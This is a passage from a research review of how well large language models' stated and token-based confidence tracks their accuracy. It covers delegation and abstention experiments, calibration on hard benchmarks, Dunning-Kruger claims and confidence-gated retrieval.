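Before Servajean and Servajean, Guoqing Wang and colleagues separated a model's ability from its metacognition in *Decoupling Metacognition from Cognition* (2025). Servajean and Servajean note that this earlier method was close to meta-d', under other names. Their own study is unusual in its large samples and in using tasks that suit the measure. However, every sentence in these tasks gave the models some evidence for the answer, and no task asked for a fact that a model might never have learned. Servajean and Servajean say that their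 article does not address hallucination, in which a model states an error as an undisputed fact.

### Round numbers

Most studies of stated confidence use a scale from 0 to 100. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, found that models use very little of this range. They gave six models about 3,100 questions on academic subjects, mathematics and common misconceptions. Depending on the model, the three most frequent numbers accounted for 78% to 92% of the ratings, and no model used more than 28 of the 101 possible values. GPT-5.2 gave 95 most often. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave a confidence of 100 for 68% of its answers, but only 79% of those were right.

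Such coarse ratings are of limited use to an overseer. In a hundred answers like Gemini's, 68 would have a confidence of 100, and about 14 of these would be wrong. Even with the strictest rule, "check everything below 100", the overseer would check 32 answers and miss all of these errors.

These figures are hard to reconcile with the AUROC of 0.79 that Dai and Wang report for Gemini. The model got 78% of the questions right, so the answers it gave with a confidence of 100 were barely more accurate than the rest. In a single set of answers with these proportions, the AUROC could not exceed about 0.57. The figures are averages over three sets of questions, which may explain part of the gap, but probably not all of it.

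The models' confidence ratings also depended on the scale. When the prompt asked for a rating between 60 and 100, the ratings stayed close to the top instead of spreading over the new range. On a deliberately odd scale from 3 to 38, up to 21% of a model's ratings fell well outside the permitted range. A stated confidence of 95 therefore partly reflects which numbers a model tends to write.

Dai and Wang recommend a confidence scale from 0 to 20 because it gave every model a higher M-ratio than the usual scale (0.95 compared with 0.92 for GPT-5.2). The advice may be sound, but their M-ratio is weak support for it because they calculated both d' and meta-d' by comparing the confidence of right and wrong answers. Cacioli stopped using the M-ratio on open questions because of the same fault.

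### A false finding from a scoring error

Cacioli's study shows that an error in marking answers can easily be mistaken for a finding about metacognition. He tested two versions of Llama 3, one Mistral model and one Gemma model, each with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Each model answered 5,000 questions from TriviaQA, a public set of trivia questions, and 3,000 from another set, Natural Questions. It answered every question at seven randomness settings, which gave 224,000 answers across the four models. Cacioli measured confidence as the average log-probability of the tokens in each answer, so the study did not directly test the confidence that models state in words.

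The first version of the paper compared the models' M-ratios. Cacioli later found that these followed something else almost exactly, namely whether confidence varied more among a model's right answers or among its wrong ones. The second version therefore used the information ratio, the share of the uncertainty about correctness that confidence removes. It reported a striking pattern on the trivia questions:

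| Model | Share right | Information ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 42.7% | 0.328 |
| Llama-3-8B-Base | 42.8% | 0.292 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 54.3% | 0.276 |
| Gemma-2-9B-Instruct | 60.0% | 0.143 |

The less accurate a model was, the better its confidence predicted which answers were right. Cacioli cautioned that four models are a small sample, and suggested that weak models make many obvious errors with low confidence, while strong models' remaining errors are near misses that are harder to detect. He had registered his original analysis in advance, tested the ratios against chance and checked them on the second set of questions.

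The real problem, which none of these precautions could reveal, was that the marking program accepted an answer only if its text matched a listed answer exactly or almost exactly. If the listed answer was "Jane Austen", a model that wrote "It was the novelist Jane Austen" got no credit. Mistral gave the longest answers, so it lost the most marks. If longer answers also tend to have lower token probabilities, the confidence signal will seem to predict errors when it is partly predicting length.

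The third version, from July 2026, also counts longer answers as correct if they contain the listed one, and Cacioli withdrew the finding. The rank correlation between accuracy and the information ratio weakened from −1 to −0.80 on TriviaQA and disappeared on Natural Questions. With four models, a correlation of −0.80 or lower would occur by chance one time in six. The explanation about near misses was reasonable, but little evidence remained of the pattern it was meant to explain.

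Several results survived. The most informative model still had nearly twice the information ratio of the least informative, and Gemma remained the lowest on both sets of questions. For three of the four models, raising the randomness setting reduced accuracy while leaving the information ratio almost unchanged. The ratio also varied by subject:

| Subject | Gemma | Mistral | Llama-3-Base | Llama-3-Instruct |
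|---|---|---|---|---|
| Popular culture | 0.275 | 0.303 | 0.331 | 0.345 |
| Arts and literature | 0.191 | 0.213 | 0.324 | 0.314 |
| Sports | 0.127 | 0.213 | 0.269 | 0.350 |
| History and politics | 0.143 | 0.192 | 0.297 | 0.244 |
| Geography | 0.084 | 0.184 | 0.284 | 0.241 |
| Science and technology | 0.079 | 0.148 | 0.256 | 0.140 |

The confidence signal was weakest in science and technology for every model, although Gemma's was nearly as weak in geography. A user who had learned to trust Gemma's confidence on popular culture would find it much less helpful on science. The information ratio also depends on how much a model knows, so these results do not show that the models monitor themselves worse in science.

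Cacioli also calculated how accurate each model would be if only the half of its answers with the highest confidence were kept. Accuracy rose from 47.8% to 74.0% for Llama-3-Base, from 58.4% to 82.8% for Llama-3-Instruct and from 62.7% to 80.1% for Gemma. Gemma was therefore more accurate than Llama-3-Instruct across all answers, but less accurate across the half that was kept. The gains followed the order of the information ratios, which Cacioli takes as support for the measure. But a less accurate model has more room to gain. As a share of the largest possible gain, Llama-3-Instruct achieved 59%, Llama-3-Base 55% and Gemma 47%, so only Gemma's last place in the ranking is clear.

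The corrected figures are still provisional. People checked a further sample of answers from seven models and found that 18% of those the new program rejected were right, and this rate still differed between models by a factor of 2.4. Small differences in the models' measured metacognition may therefore be due to how accurately the program grades their answers.

### Delegating a question and answering it again

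Animals cannot rate their confidence, so researchers let them opt out of a test and see whether they do so when they are likely to fail. *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (Ackerman, 2025) adapted this idea for language models released between early 2024 and August 2025.

In Ackerman's Delegate Game, the prompt shows the model how a teammate did on some earlier questions. For each new question, the model can answer or pass it to the teammate, and the team tries to get as many right as possible. Ackerman had already tested the models on the same questions, so he could check whether they passed the teammate the ones they had got wrong. The questions covered obscure facts and graduate-level science, each in multiple-choice and short-answer formats.

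A model could play well without sensing its own uncertainty by passing on questions that look hard. Ackerman therefore controlled for visible features such as topic and length and, for some models, their guesses about how many college-educated people would know the answer. Many models still passed more often on questions they had got wrong, but the correlation was weak, at most 0.3 for any model on any set of questions.

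This test is demanding because it requires the model both to have a signal that predicts its errors and to use that signal. To measure use alone, Ackerman correlated the model's decisions to delegate with how evenly it had earlier spread its token probabilities over the possible answers. An even spread indicates uncertainty, whether or not the answer is wrong. The correlation reached nearly 0.5 for the best model. Models therefore seem to act on some internal signal of uncertainty, but that signal predicts their errors only moderately well.

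The models made poor use of the teammate. Dividing the questions well would let the team outperform either member alone, but only Claude 3.5 Sonnet achieved this, by 5.4 and 8.6 percentage points on two of the sets. OpenAI's models tended to answer questions themselves even when the teammate was better, and some models were very reluctant to delegate to a teammate that had got everything right. Models also misread the visible clues. Several delegated questions with numerical answers, although they were better than average at these.

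Ackerman's Second Chance Game tests whether a model can anticipate its own answer. The prompt repeats a question the model has already answered, states that the first answer was wrong, and asks for a different one. The prompt omits the first answer, so the model has to work out what it would have said and avoid it. For comparison, Ackerman also told the models that their first answer had been "lost in transmission" and asked them to choose again.

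Many models changed their answers more often when told that the first was wrong, but at best about half as often as they should have. Some of this increase could come from choosing an unlikely option or answering more randomly. Only GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini showed results on both sets of multiple-choice questions that these strategies could not explain. Newer models generally did better in both games, so current models may well do better than the best ones Ackerman tested.

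### Changing confidence inside a model

Ackerman had to infer the internal signal from the models' outputs. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, tried to manipulate the signal itself. They turned 1,000 difficult factual questions into four-option multiple-choice questions. The models answered every question, and the researchers recorded the token probability of each chosen option, rescaled to match accuracy on other questions. They then asked the questions again with a fifth option, abstention. The prompt warned that some questions might have no correct answer and that it was "better to be safe than sorry".

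When it was allowed to abstain, GPT-4o declined 566 of the 1,000 questions. Its confidence in the first round was a far better predictor of which questions it declined than their difficulty, their wording or the availability of relevant documents. At a confidence of 77%, it was equally likely to answer or decline. Because the model could not abstain in the first round, the link between its confidence then and its later decisions is good evidence that the same uncertainty affects both its answers and its decisions to decline.

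But declining did not help much. GPT-4o gave 637 right answers and 363 wrong ones in the first round, and 300 right and 134 wrong in the second. It lost 337 right answers to avoid 229 errors, and the accuracy of the answers it gave rose only from 64% to 69%. On the separate questions used for rescaling, its confidence had an AUROC of 0.90. If that also holds for the test questions, a rough calculation suggests that about 94% of the remaining answers would have been right if the 566 least confident had been dropped. The model's token probabilities apparently predicted its errors much better than its choices to decline did.

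For the causal test, Kumaran and colleagues used Gemma 3 27B, whose activations they could alter. They took 50 questions that the model had answered correctly. On 25 of them it strongly favoured its answer over abstaining, and on the other 25 only slightly. The difference between the two groups' average activations gave a direction from low to high confidence. The researchers then pushed the activations one way or the other along this direction while asking the model 500 other questions. Gemma declined 28% of these questions without any push, 66.5% with the strongest push towards low confidence, and 7.0% with the strongest push towards high confidence.

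The change in abstention was large, but it is less surprising given how the researchers found the direction. They defined high confidence as a large gap between the probability of the best answer and the probability of abstaining. Pushing along this direction should widen that gap, and a model that picks the most probable option will then abstain less. For the same reason, their finding that about two thirds of the effect came from probability moving between abstention and the answers nearly restates the result. The experiment shows that researchers can control abstention from inside the model, as Kazei did with refusals, but it is weaker evidence that the model was judging its own chance of being right.

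The researchers also told the models to abstain whenever their confidence was below a given threshold. The models abstained more at higher thresholds, but they didn't follow the thresholds accurately. When GPT-4o's confidence was 80%, it should have answered at any lower threshold, but it declined half the time at a threshold of about 46%. Gemma hardly abstained until the researchers tried twenty rewordings of the instruction and chose one that worked. Llama 3.1 70B had declined only 4% of questions when first given the option to abstain, so the researchers excluded it from the analysis. The results therefore show what some models can do with a suitable prompt, and may overstate what models usually do.

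### Penalties for wrong answers

An instruction to abstain below 80% gives a model its threshold. In real decisions the threshold depends on how much harm an error would do, and a model has to work it out. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, tested whether models can do this. They told ten models that a right answer earned one point, a wrong answer cost λ points and abstaining earned nothing. If *c* is the probability of being right, the expected score for answering is

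$$c - \lambda(1-c)$$

Answering is worthwhile only when this is above zero, so *c* must be greater than λ/(1 + λ). The model should answer only if its confidence is above 50% when the penalty is 1, 91% when it is 10, and 99% when it is 100.

The models almost never abstained, however high the penalty for a wrong answer. This hurt their scores most on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions. At penalties of 10 or more, even the average stated confidence was below 91% for nine of the ten models, so by their own estimates these models should have declined many questions. Telling the models to use their confidence when deciding whether to answer made almost no difference. Their stated confidence also stayed the same as the penalty rose, as it should, because a penalty does not change whether an answer is right.

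Wang and colleagues then applied the rule themselves, discarding every answer whose stated confidence was too low for the penalty. Scores improved for all ten models. At the higher penalties, GPT-5-nano improved from −0.69 to −0.004 and Gemini-3-Flash from −0.52 to −0.17, on a scale where the worst possible score is −1. The researchers conclude that the models' stated confidence is often useful but that the models fail to use it.

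The results on this exam do not quite support that conclusion, because a model that declined every question would have scored 0, which is better than any of the ten scored even with the rule. The rule improved scores by reducing the number of answers, but the remaining answers still lost points on average. Stated confidence worked better on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions that the models answered more accurately. Averaged over all penalties, the rule again improved every model's score, and nine of the ten finished above zero. This suggests that stated confidence can guide abstention when a model knows a reasonable amount about the subject, but fails when nearly all the questions are too hard for the model.

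The models' lack of response to penalties seems to conflict with the results of Kumaran and colleagues, in which models declined many questions and responded to thresholds. The two studies used mostly different models, but their prompts probably also contributed to the difference. Kumaran and colleagues listed abstention among the numbered options and either urged caution or specified a threshold. Wang and colleagues asked for "your best answer" and gave a penalty from which the model had to work out a threshold.

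Models can respond to risk in other circumstances. In a second experiment, Servajean and Servajean warned the models that one of two answers would be very risky, and the models usually gave that answer less often. When GPT-5 judged whether sentences came from speech or writing, such a warning reduced how often it correctly gave the risky answer from about 85% to 48%, by a rough calculation from the published figures. GPT-5 could be cautious here by choosing the other answer, whereas models in the penalty test could be cautious only by not answering, which seems much harder to elicit.

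### How a useful signal can be lost

A model may contain information about its errors that its stated confidence or its choices do not show. Suppose a model's activations imply a 98% chance that one answer is right and a 91% chance for another, and a wrong answer loses 20 points. The threshold for answering is then just over 95%, so the model should give the first answer and withhold the second. If it reports 95% confidence in both, a user who applies that threshold will reject both. If it answers every question regardless, its choices will not reflect the difference, even if its token probabilities do.

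Kumaran and colleagues found evidence of the first kind of loss. They asked each model to rate its answers separately in words such as "almost certain", and compared these ratings with its token probabilities. The two measures were only loosely correlated, at about 0.3 to 0.4. In all four models they analysed, each measure helped predict abstention even when the other was known. For Gemma, they also trained probes on the activations just before it answered. The probes accounted for 39% of the variation in stated confidence and 58% in token-based confidence. Adding either measure to the activations hardly improved the prediction of the other. Both measures therefore seem to reflect only part of a richer internal state.

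A model's activations contain more information than its token probabilities, but they aren't necessarily a better guide to whether its answers are correct. Gemma's activations separated its right and wrong answers with an AUROC of only 0.59, no better than the 0.62 for its token probabilities. Neither held much information about correctness, so a better confidence scale or abstention rule would have helped only slightly. GPT-4o's token probabilities, by contrast, were apparently a good guide to its errors, but its abstentions largely didn't reflect them.

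These two situations require different remedies. If the information exists, developers can try to improve how the model reports or uses it, or an overseer can read the token probabilities directly. If it doesn't, the model needs more knowledge or a source to consult. An evaluator who finds that a model's stated confidence is uninformative should test other confidence signals on the same questions before deciding which problem the model has.

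## Whether overconfidence grows as a model's competence falls

A model is less accurate on subjects it knows less well, and to stay calibrated, its confidence must fall by the same amount as its accuracy. In most studies confidence falls by less, so overconfidence (average confidence minus the share of right answers) is greatest where the model does worst. Several researchers have compared this pattern to the Dunning-Kruger effect, but a model can show it without being especially poor at detecting which subjects it is weak in.

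### The hard-easy effect in people

People tend to be overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff described this pattern in 1977, and psychologists call it the hard-easy effect. *Confidence biases and learning among intuitive Bayesians* (2017) gives an example from a three-level task. 87% of participants passed the first level, more than their predictions implied. They overestimated their chances at the two harder levels, both before and after passing the first.

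Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, favour an explanation that draws on Erev and colleagues (1994). In this account, difficulty lowers accuracy directly but lowers confidence only if the person notices it, and people's sense of difficulty is noisy.

Suppose a quiz has equal numbers of easy and hard questions, and a person gets 90% of the easy ones and 50% of the hard ones right. The person correctly judges whether a question is easy or hard 75% of the time. They will then get 80% of the questions that seem easy right (0.75 × 90% + 0.25 × 50%), and 60% of those that seem hard. If they report these two figures as their confidence, they are perfectly calibrated overall. Yet their average confidence is 75% on the truly easy questions, 15 points too low, and 65% on the truly hard ones, 15 points too high.

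Researchers measure calibration by grouping answers by confidence, whereas the hard-easy effect appears when they group answers by difficulty, so a perfectly calibrated person can still show the effect. This is another case of regression to the mean. But such noise only pulls confidence towards the average, so it cannot explain why someone is overconfident across a whole test.

### Answerers with constant confidence

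An answerer that ignores difficulty altogether shows the pattern even more strongly. The table compares three imaginary answerers in three subjects. Each cell gives confidence, then how many points too high or too low it is.

| Answerer | Subject with 90% right | Subject with 60% right | Subject with 20% right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 80% (−10) | 80% (+20) | 80% (+60) |
| Half-responsive | 80% (−10) | 65% (+5) | 45% (+25) |
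| Blind only when weak | 90% (0) | 60% (0) | 60% (+40) |

All three models are most overconfident in their worst subject, but only the last has a problem specific to that subject. Its confidence tracks its accuracy perfectly from 90% down to 60%, but not below that.

The first two answerers follow the same kind of rule:

$$\text{confidence} = k + b \times \text{accuracy}$$

Here *b* is how far confidence moves when accuracy moves by one point. It is 0 for the constant answerer and 0.5 for the half-responsive one. Subtracting accuracy from both sides gives

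$$\text{overconfidence} = k - (1-b) \times \text{accuracy}$$

Whenever *b*, the slope of confidence against accuracy, is below 1, overconfidence rises as accuracy falls. A graph showing that rise therefore shows only that confidence responds too weakly to accuracy. If weak subjects were especially bad at judging their own accuracy, *b* would be smaller among them than among strong subjects.

Some real models express nearly constant confidence. In *The Confidence-Competence Gap in Large Language Models*, Singh, Devkota and colleagues (2023) asked nine models 40 questions. GPT-4 expressed high confidence in all 40 of its answers, 15 of which were wrong. The researchers saw a resemblance to the Dunning-Kruger effect but cautioned that their evidence was not definitive. High confidence on every question does not show that a model is especially bad at judging its answers to the hard ones.

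In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol still gave almost all its answers a confidence between 90% and 100%. Its confidence averaged about 98%, but it was right about 82% of the time. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 used a wider range of confidence levels. It was close to calibrated in the ordinary condition and mildly overconfident when the evidence was buried.

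### Eleven models on tests of different difficulty

Michael and colleagues tested eleven models from 2024 and 2025, made by Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Five were reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The researchers registered their plan in advance. Across all questions, the models' average confidence was 88% and their accuracy was 79%.

The gap varied greatly between tests. The table averages the published figures for the eleven models on four sets of questions that they had to answer themselves.

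| Questions | Right | Confidence | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| School science | 96% | 91% | −5 |
| Reading comprehension (from the SAT) | 94% | 82% | −12 |
| True-or-false trivia | 82% | 92% | +10 |
| Logical reasoning (from the LSAT) | 59% | 84% | +25 |

This looks like the hard-easy effect, but difficulty is not the only difference between the tests. The models were more underconfident on the reading questions than on the science questions, although the reading was slightly harder for them. On another set, the models judged ready-made answers and gave them an average confidence of 69%, while 52% were true. The prompt presented each answer as the model's own earlier work, which may have raised that confidence. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) reports that models are more confident in an answer when it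 appears to be theirs than when a user supplies it.

The average for the logic questions combines two very different groups of models. Four models got about 96% right, while the other seven got between 29% and 45% right, or 37% on average. The strong models' average confidence was 94% and the weak models' was 78%, so they differed by 59 points in accuracy but only 16 in confidence. Only 86 questions remained after the researchers removed those that some model had not answered in a usable form, but chance could not produce a gap this large on 86 questions.

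These seven models are the closest match to Kruger and Dunning's bottom quartile, and they overrated themselves by about 41 points. But the comparison does not show that they had less insight than the strong models, because the averages would have been the same if all eleven models had followed a single rule with a *b* of about 0.27.

### A task with known difficulty

Michael and colleagues created LifeEval, a task that varies difficulty without changing the subject. The prompt describes an American man or woman who has reached a certain age, such as 25. The model guesses how old the person will be at death and gives the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. A wider margin makes the question easier.

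The researchers did not need to wait for anyone to die, because US government life tables give the chance of dying at each age. For a guess *g* and a margin of *r* years, the true probability of success is

$$p = \sum_{i=g-r}^{g+r} S_i \, q_i$$

where *S<sub>i</sub>* is the chance that the person lives to age *i*, and *q<sub>i</sub>* is the chance that someone who reaches that age dies before the next. The researchers measured a question's difficulty by how likely even the best possible guess was to fail. This satisfies the requirement for an independent measure of difficulty, since a lucky or unlucky answer cannot affect it.

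With a margin of 1 year, the models' average confidence was 34.2%, but their guesses had a 9.6% chance of success. With a margin of 20 years, confidence was 80.5% and the chance of success was 92.0%. The models were therefore overconfident by about 25 points on the hardest questions and underconfident by about 12 points on the easiest. Between the two margins, confidence rose by only 46 points while the chance of success rose by 82, which implies a *b* of about 0.56.

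That average combines models that behaved very differently. For each model, the researchers calculated the slope of overconfidence against difficulty. A slope of 0 means confidence fell in step with rising difficulty, and a slope near 1 means confidence hardly changed. Claude Haiku 3 had a slope of 0.996 and an average confidence of about 80%, so it behaved much like the constant answerer in the earlier table. The two Llama models had slopes of 0.87 and 0.94, and GPT-4o had a slope of 0.60. The five reasoning models ranged from 0.33 for Claude Sonnet 4 down to 0.05 for DeepSeek-R1.

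Some of the reasoning models had probably seen the life tables in training, but this does not explain their whole advantage. Michael and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4 check the models' written reasoning for signs of the tables. It found strong evidence in about 71% of the answers from DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, in half of those from OpenAI's o3, and in almost none from the two Claude reasoning models (one of which was the judge). On answers that showed no sign of the tables, the two Claude models had slopes of 0.18 and 0.26, far below those of most ordinary chat models.

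The reasoning itself may not have produced the advantage, because the reasoning models also differ from the others in age and training. *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (2026) cites a study by Lacombe and colleagues in which allowing models to reason for longer made them more overconfident. It also cites Wen and colleagues, who found the human hard-easy pattern in larger models but overconfidence at every level in smaller ones. Michael and colleagues' results are consistent with the latter finding, since their smallest model, Llama 3.1 8B, was overconfident on average in all six sets of questions, while the other ten models were underconfident on the reading questions.

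LifeEval has a more basic limit as a test of how models behave when they lack knowledge. The best possible guesses would have been right 56.8% of the time on average, and the models' guesses were right between 48% and 55% of the time, so the models knew nearly everything about life expectancy that would have helped them. The narrow margins were hard because nobody can predict a death to within a year, and the prompt stated how narrow the margin was. If some models barely lower their confidence when the question states what makes it difficult, we should not expect them to do better when they lack a fact and nothing in the question reveals this.

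### Very hard questions

Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Humanity's Last Exam*, collected 2,500 expert questions and asked models to give a confidence from 0% to 100% with each answer. They measured calibration with a variant of ECE that squares the gap in each bin before averaging and then takes the square root, so large gaps count for more. The models available in early 2025 did very badly. GPT-4o, for example, was right 2.7% of the time and had a calibration error of 89 points.

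Newer models have smaller calibration errors, but this does not always mean that they are more cautious. A model's calibration error cannot be smaller than the gap between its average confidence and its accuracy, so adding its accuracy and calibration error gives a rough upper limit on its average confidence. The table shows this limit for some early models and for later ones. The figures for the later models come from an encyclopaedia entry, also called *Humanity's Last Exam*, dated February 2026.

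| Model | Right | Calibration error | Average confidence at most about |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.7% | 89 | 92% |
| o1 | 8.0% | 83 | 91% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 8.5% | 73 | 82% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 24.4% | 67 | 91% |
| GPT-5 Pro | 31.6% | 49 | 81% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 34.4% | 46 | 80% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 45.9% | 50 | 96% |

Gemini's calibration error is 39 points lower than GPT-4o's, and its accuracy is 43 points higher. Its confidence may be no lower than GPT-4o's. If a model always reported 92% confidence, its calibration error would shrink in the same way as it learned more answers.

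Other models have become more cautious. On Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* leaderboard in September 2026, the top model had an accuracy of 54.8% and a calibration error of 39. The next two were almost equally accurate, at 46.5% and 46.4%, but had errors of 20 and 51. The model with the error of 20 cannot have had an average confidence much above 67%. Lower on the list, two models that got just over 20% right had errors of 34 and 72. Models with such similar scores would not differ this much if low competence alone determined overconfidence, so training probably has a large influence too.

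The exam also makes the early models look worse than they would on a random set of equally obscure questions. Phan and colleagues accepted a question for human review only if several leading models had failed it (or, for multiple-choice questions, had done no better than guessing). About 13,000 of more than 70,000 attempts passed this filter. Choosing questions that models got wrong favours ones that look answerable but mislead the models. Mistakes in the answer key may add to the effect. According to the encyclopaedia entry, an investigation by FutureHouse suggested that around 30% of the answers to the text-only chemistry and biology questions could be wrong. A model that gives the right answer when the key is wrong will seem overconfident.

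The calibration error also doesn't measure how often models make things up, although Phan and colleagues treat it as a sign of this. Kalai and colleagues point out that a model could invent every answer and still have a calibration error of zero if it gave each one a confidence of 0%.

Research mathematics is an even harder test. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 unsolved problems in geometric analysis that it had at least a 50% chance of resolving, and to estimate its chance for each. The researchers removed 13 problems, mostly because they were already solved or had faulty wording. The model's estimates for the other 87 averaged 61.7%, which implies about 54 solutions, but it solved nine.

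Solving nine open problems is impressive, but the model's probability estimates were less accurate than an estimate of 50% for every problem would have been (average squared error of 0.35 compared with 0.25). This is partly because of how the problems were selected. When a model with noisy judgements lists promising problems, it will include more that it overrates than underrates. The model also had no way to report a chance below 50%. The study therefore shows that the model was badly overconfident about problems it had picked as promising, but cannot show what chances it would have given to problems that seemed hopeless.

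Models can report very low confidence when a question is obviously unanswerable. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) gave fifteen models several kinds of question, including some whose answers they could not know. On these, models typically reported 25% confidence, the level the test assigned to "I don't know", and were right more often than that. Even a model that was severely overconfident on spatial puzzles and questions about looking up words was slightly underconfident on the unknowable questions. Lack of knowledge therefore does not produce overconfidence by itself. The greater risk seems to come from questions that look answerable, as with the Israeli students who felt they knew where Yale was.

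### A Dunning-Kruger claim about programming languages

*Do Code Models Suffer from the Dunning-Kruger Effect?* (2025) claims most directly that models share this human bias. Six models, including GPT-4o and the much smaller Mistral 7B, answered multiple-choice questions about 37 programming languages. The paper reports that weaker models are more overconfident, and that all six are more overconfident in rare languages.

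The study measured confidence in two ways. For absolute confidence, the model gave each answer a number from 0 to 1. For relative confidence, it was given two questions at a time and chose the one it was more confident of answering. The researchers turned these choices into scores with Elo, the rating system used in chess, and with a similar system called TrueSkill. They rescaled the scores so that the lowest became 0 and the highest 100.

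The graphs show that models were more overconfident in programming languages they knew poorly, such as COBOL, Prolog and Ceylon, and were calibrated or underconfident in Python and JavaScript. This is plausible because models learn rare material less reliably, according to *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, a survey by Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026).

The paper's main statistical result does not support the claim that overconfidence grows as competence falls. The paper reports a rank correlation of 0.775 between true performance and "overestimation", which it defines as perceived minus actual performance. But the values in its tables are absolute confidence minus relative confidence, which does not involve actual performance. The correlation is also positive, and the paper accordingly states that overestimation is higher for models and languages with better performance, which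 is the opposite of the Dunning-Kruger effect.

Relative confidence cannot substitute for actual performance, because the rescaling gives a model's least preferred question a 0 and its most preferred a 100 whether it gets every question right or every question wrong. The scores rank questions by the model's preference without measuring how many it predicts it will get right. The gap between strong models' relative scores and their higher accuracy is therefore weak evidence of underconfidence, though the paper suggests it may be a sign of that.

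The tables also seem to contain an error. One gives results for the 37 languages and the six models that are identical to the last digit, including a probability of about 2 in 100 million that the correlation arose by chance. That figure is plausible for 37 languages but not for six models, where even a perfect match between two rankings would occur by chance one time in 720. The same three correlations also appear in an experiment with eight languages, so at least some of these rows must be wrong.

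Another table reports a correlation of 0.797 between a language's rarity and perceived performance, which shows that confidence varies with a language's popularity. The result is presented as a link between rarity and overconfidence, but the comparison leaves out accuracy, so it doesn't show that confidence exceeds accuracy by more in rare languages.

The graphs remain the best evidence in the study. Their main weakness is that the researchers did not compare their models with an answerer of constant confidence, which would be most overconfident in COBOL and least in Python simply because its accuracy would be lowest in COBOL and highest in Python. Using the same questions to measure both skill and error is a smaller problem. Most languages had about 1,000 questions, so luck would typically change a model's accuracy by only one or two percentage points, though it matters more for Ceylon,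 which had 90.

A better test would use their data to compare how much a model's confidence changes with its accuracy in its weaker half of the languages and in its stronger half. Michael and colleagues' slopes do not answer the question either, because each comes from one straight line fitted across all levels of difficulty, which cannot show whether confidence stops changing at the hardest levels.

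### The danger without a special blindness

Current evidence therefore gives no good reason to think that models get worse at judging their own answers as they become less competent. But a user who asks about an obscure programming language faces the same risk of error whether or not they do. If the model reports 80% confidence and is right 20% of the time, four out of five answers that the user relies on will be wrong, even if the model reports 80% confidence on every topic.

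Users cannot solve the problem by subtracting a fixed amount from every confidence figure. In Michael and colleagues' study, the models were overconfident by 9 points on average. Subtracting 9 points from every figure would have left the seven weaker models' confidence on the logic questions at 69%, though they were right only 37% of the time. On the reading questions, it would have lowered the eleven models' average confidence from 82% to 73%, though they were right 94% of the time. A useful correction depends on how accurate the model is in the subject, and people who turn to a model because they cannot check its answers are the least likely to know that.

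## Whether confidence separates right answers from wrong ones at the edge of knowledge

A model's confidence can be too high on every unfamiliar question and still help an overseer, as long as it is lower for wrong answers than for right ones. The overseer can then check the lowest-rated answers first. Studies that measure how well confidence separates the two report AUROCs from about 0.3 to above 0.9. Much of this disagreement comes from differences in the questions the researchers asked.

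### How a good overall score can hide failure

Suppose a model answers 700 familiar questions with 90% accuracy and 300 unfamiliar ones with 10% accuracy. Its confidence has only two levels, high for familiar questions and low for unfamiliar ones.

| Confidence | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| High (familiar) | 630 | 70 |
| Low (unfamiliar) | 30 | 270 |

For a signal with two levels, the AUROC depends only on how often right and wrong answers receive the higher one:

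$$\mathrm{AUROC} = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\bigl[P(\text{high}\mid\text{right}) - P(\text{high}\mid\text{wrong})\bigr]$$

Here 95.5% of right answers and 20.6% of wrong answers have high confidence, so the AUROC is 0.87. Within each group it is only 0.5, as in the earlier example of two hundred questions.

An overseer with time to check 300 answers would still benefit from this signal, because checking the low-confidence answers would catch 270 of the 340 errors, while checking 300 at random would catch about 102. But a user who asks only about unfamiliar subjects could not use it to pick out the 10% of answers that are right. Real models may behave somewhat like this, since some contain features that distinguish familiar names from unfamiliar ones without showing whether the model knows the particular fact.

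The overall AUROC also depends on the mix of questions. The same model and signal would score 0.90 on a test with 500 familiar and 500 unfamiliar questions, but 0.61 on one with 970 familiar and 30 unfamiliar questions. Two tests may therefore give different AUROCs only because they contain different proportions of unfamiliar questions.

### Specialist medical questions

*Confidence-Based Adaptive Retrieval Fails Where It Matters Most* (She, Deng et al., 2026) tests the use of a model's confidence to decide when to use retrieval, which means searching a collection of documents and adding the results to the model's prompt. Retrieval takes time and irrelevant text can mislead the model, so some systems retrieve only when confidence is low. This works only if low confidence identifies the questions on which the model needs help.

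The main experiment used Qwen2.5-32B, an open model from Alibaba, and 500 questions from each of three multiple-choice tests. The AUROCs in the table are for the margin, the gap between the probabilities of the model's first and second choices.

| Test | Options | Right without retrieval | Right with retrieval | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US medical licensing exam | 4 | 72.2% | 74.6% | 0.781 |
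| Health and biology | 3–10 | 80.8% | 79.4% | 0.891 |
| Specialist medicine | 10 | 14.8% | 26.0% | 0.506 |

Confidence separated right answers from wrong ones on the two tests where retrieval made little difference, but did no better than chance on the specialist test, where retrieval helped most.

The researchers then compared five signals on 200 of the specialist questions. Three came from the probabilities of the answer options: the highest probability, the margin, and the entropy, which measures how evenly the probabilities are spread. Each had an AUROC of about 0.39. Stated confidence on a five-point scale also scored 0.39, and agreement among five samples scored 0.52.

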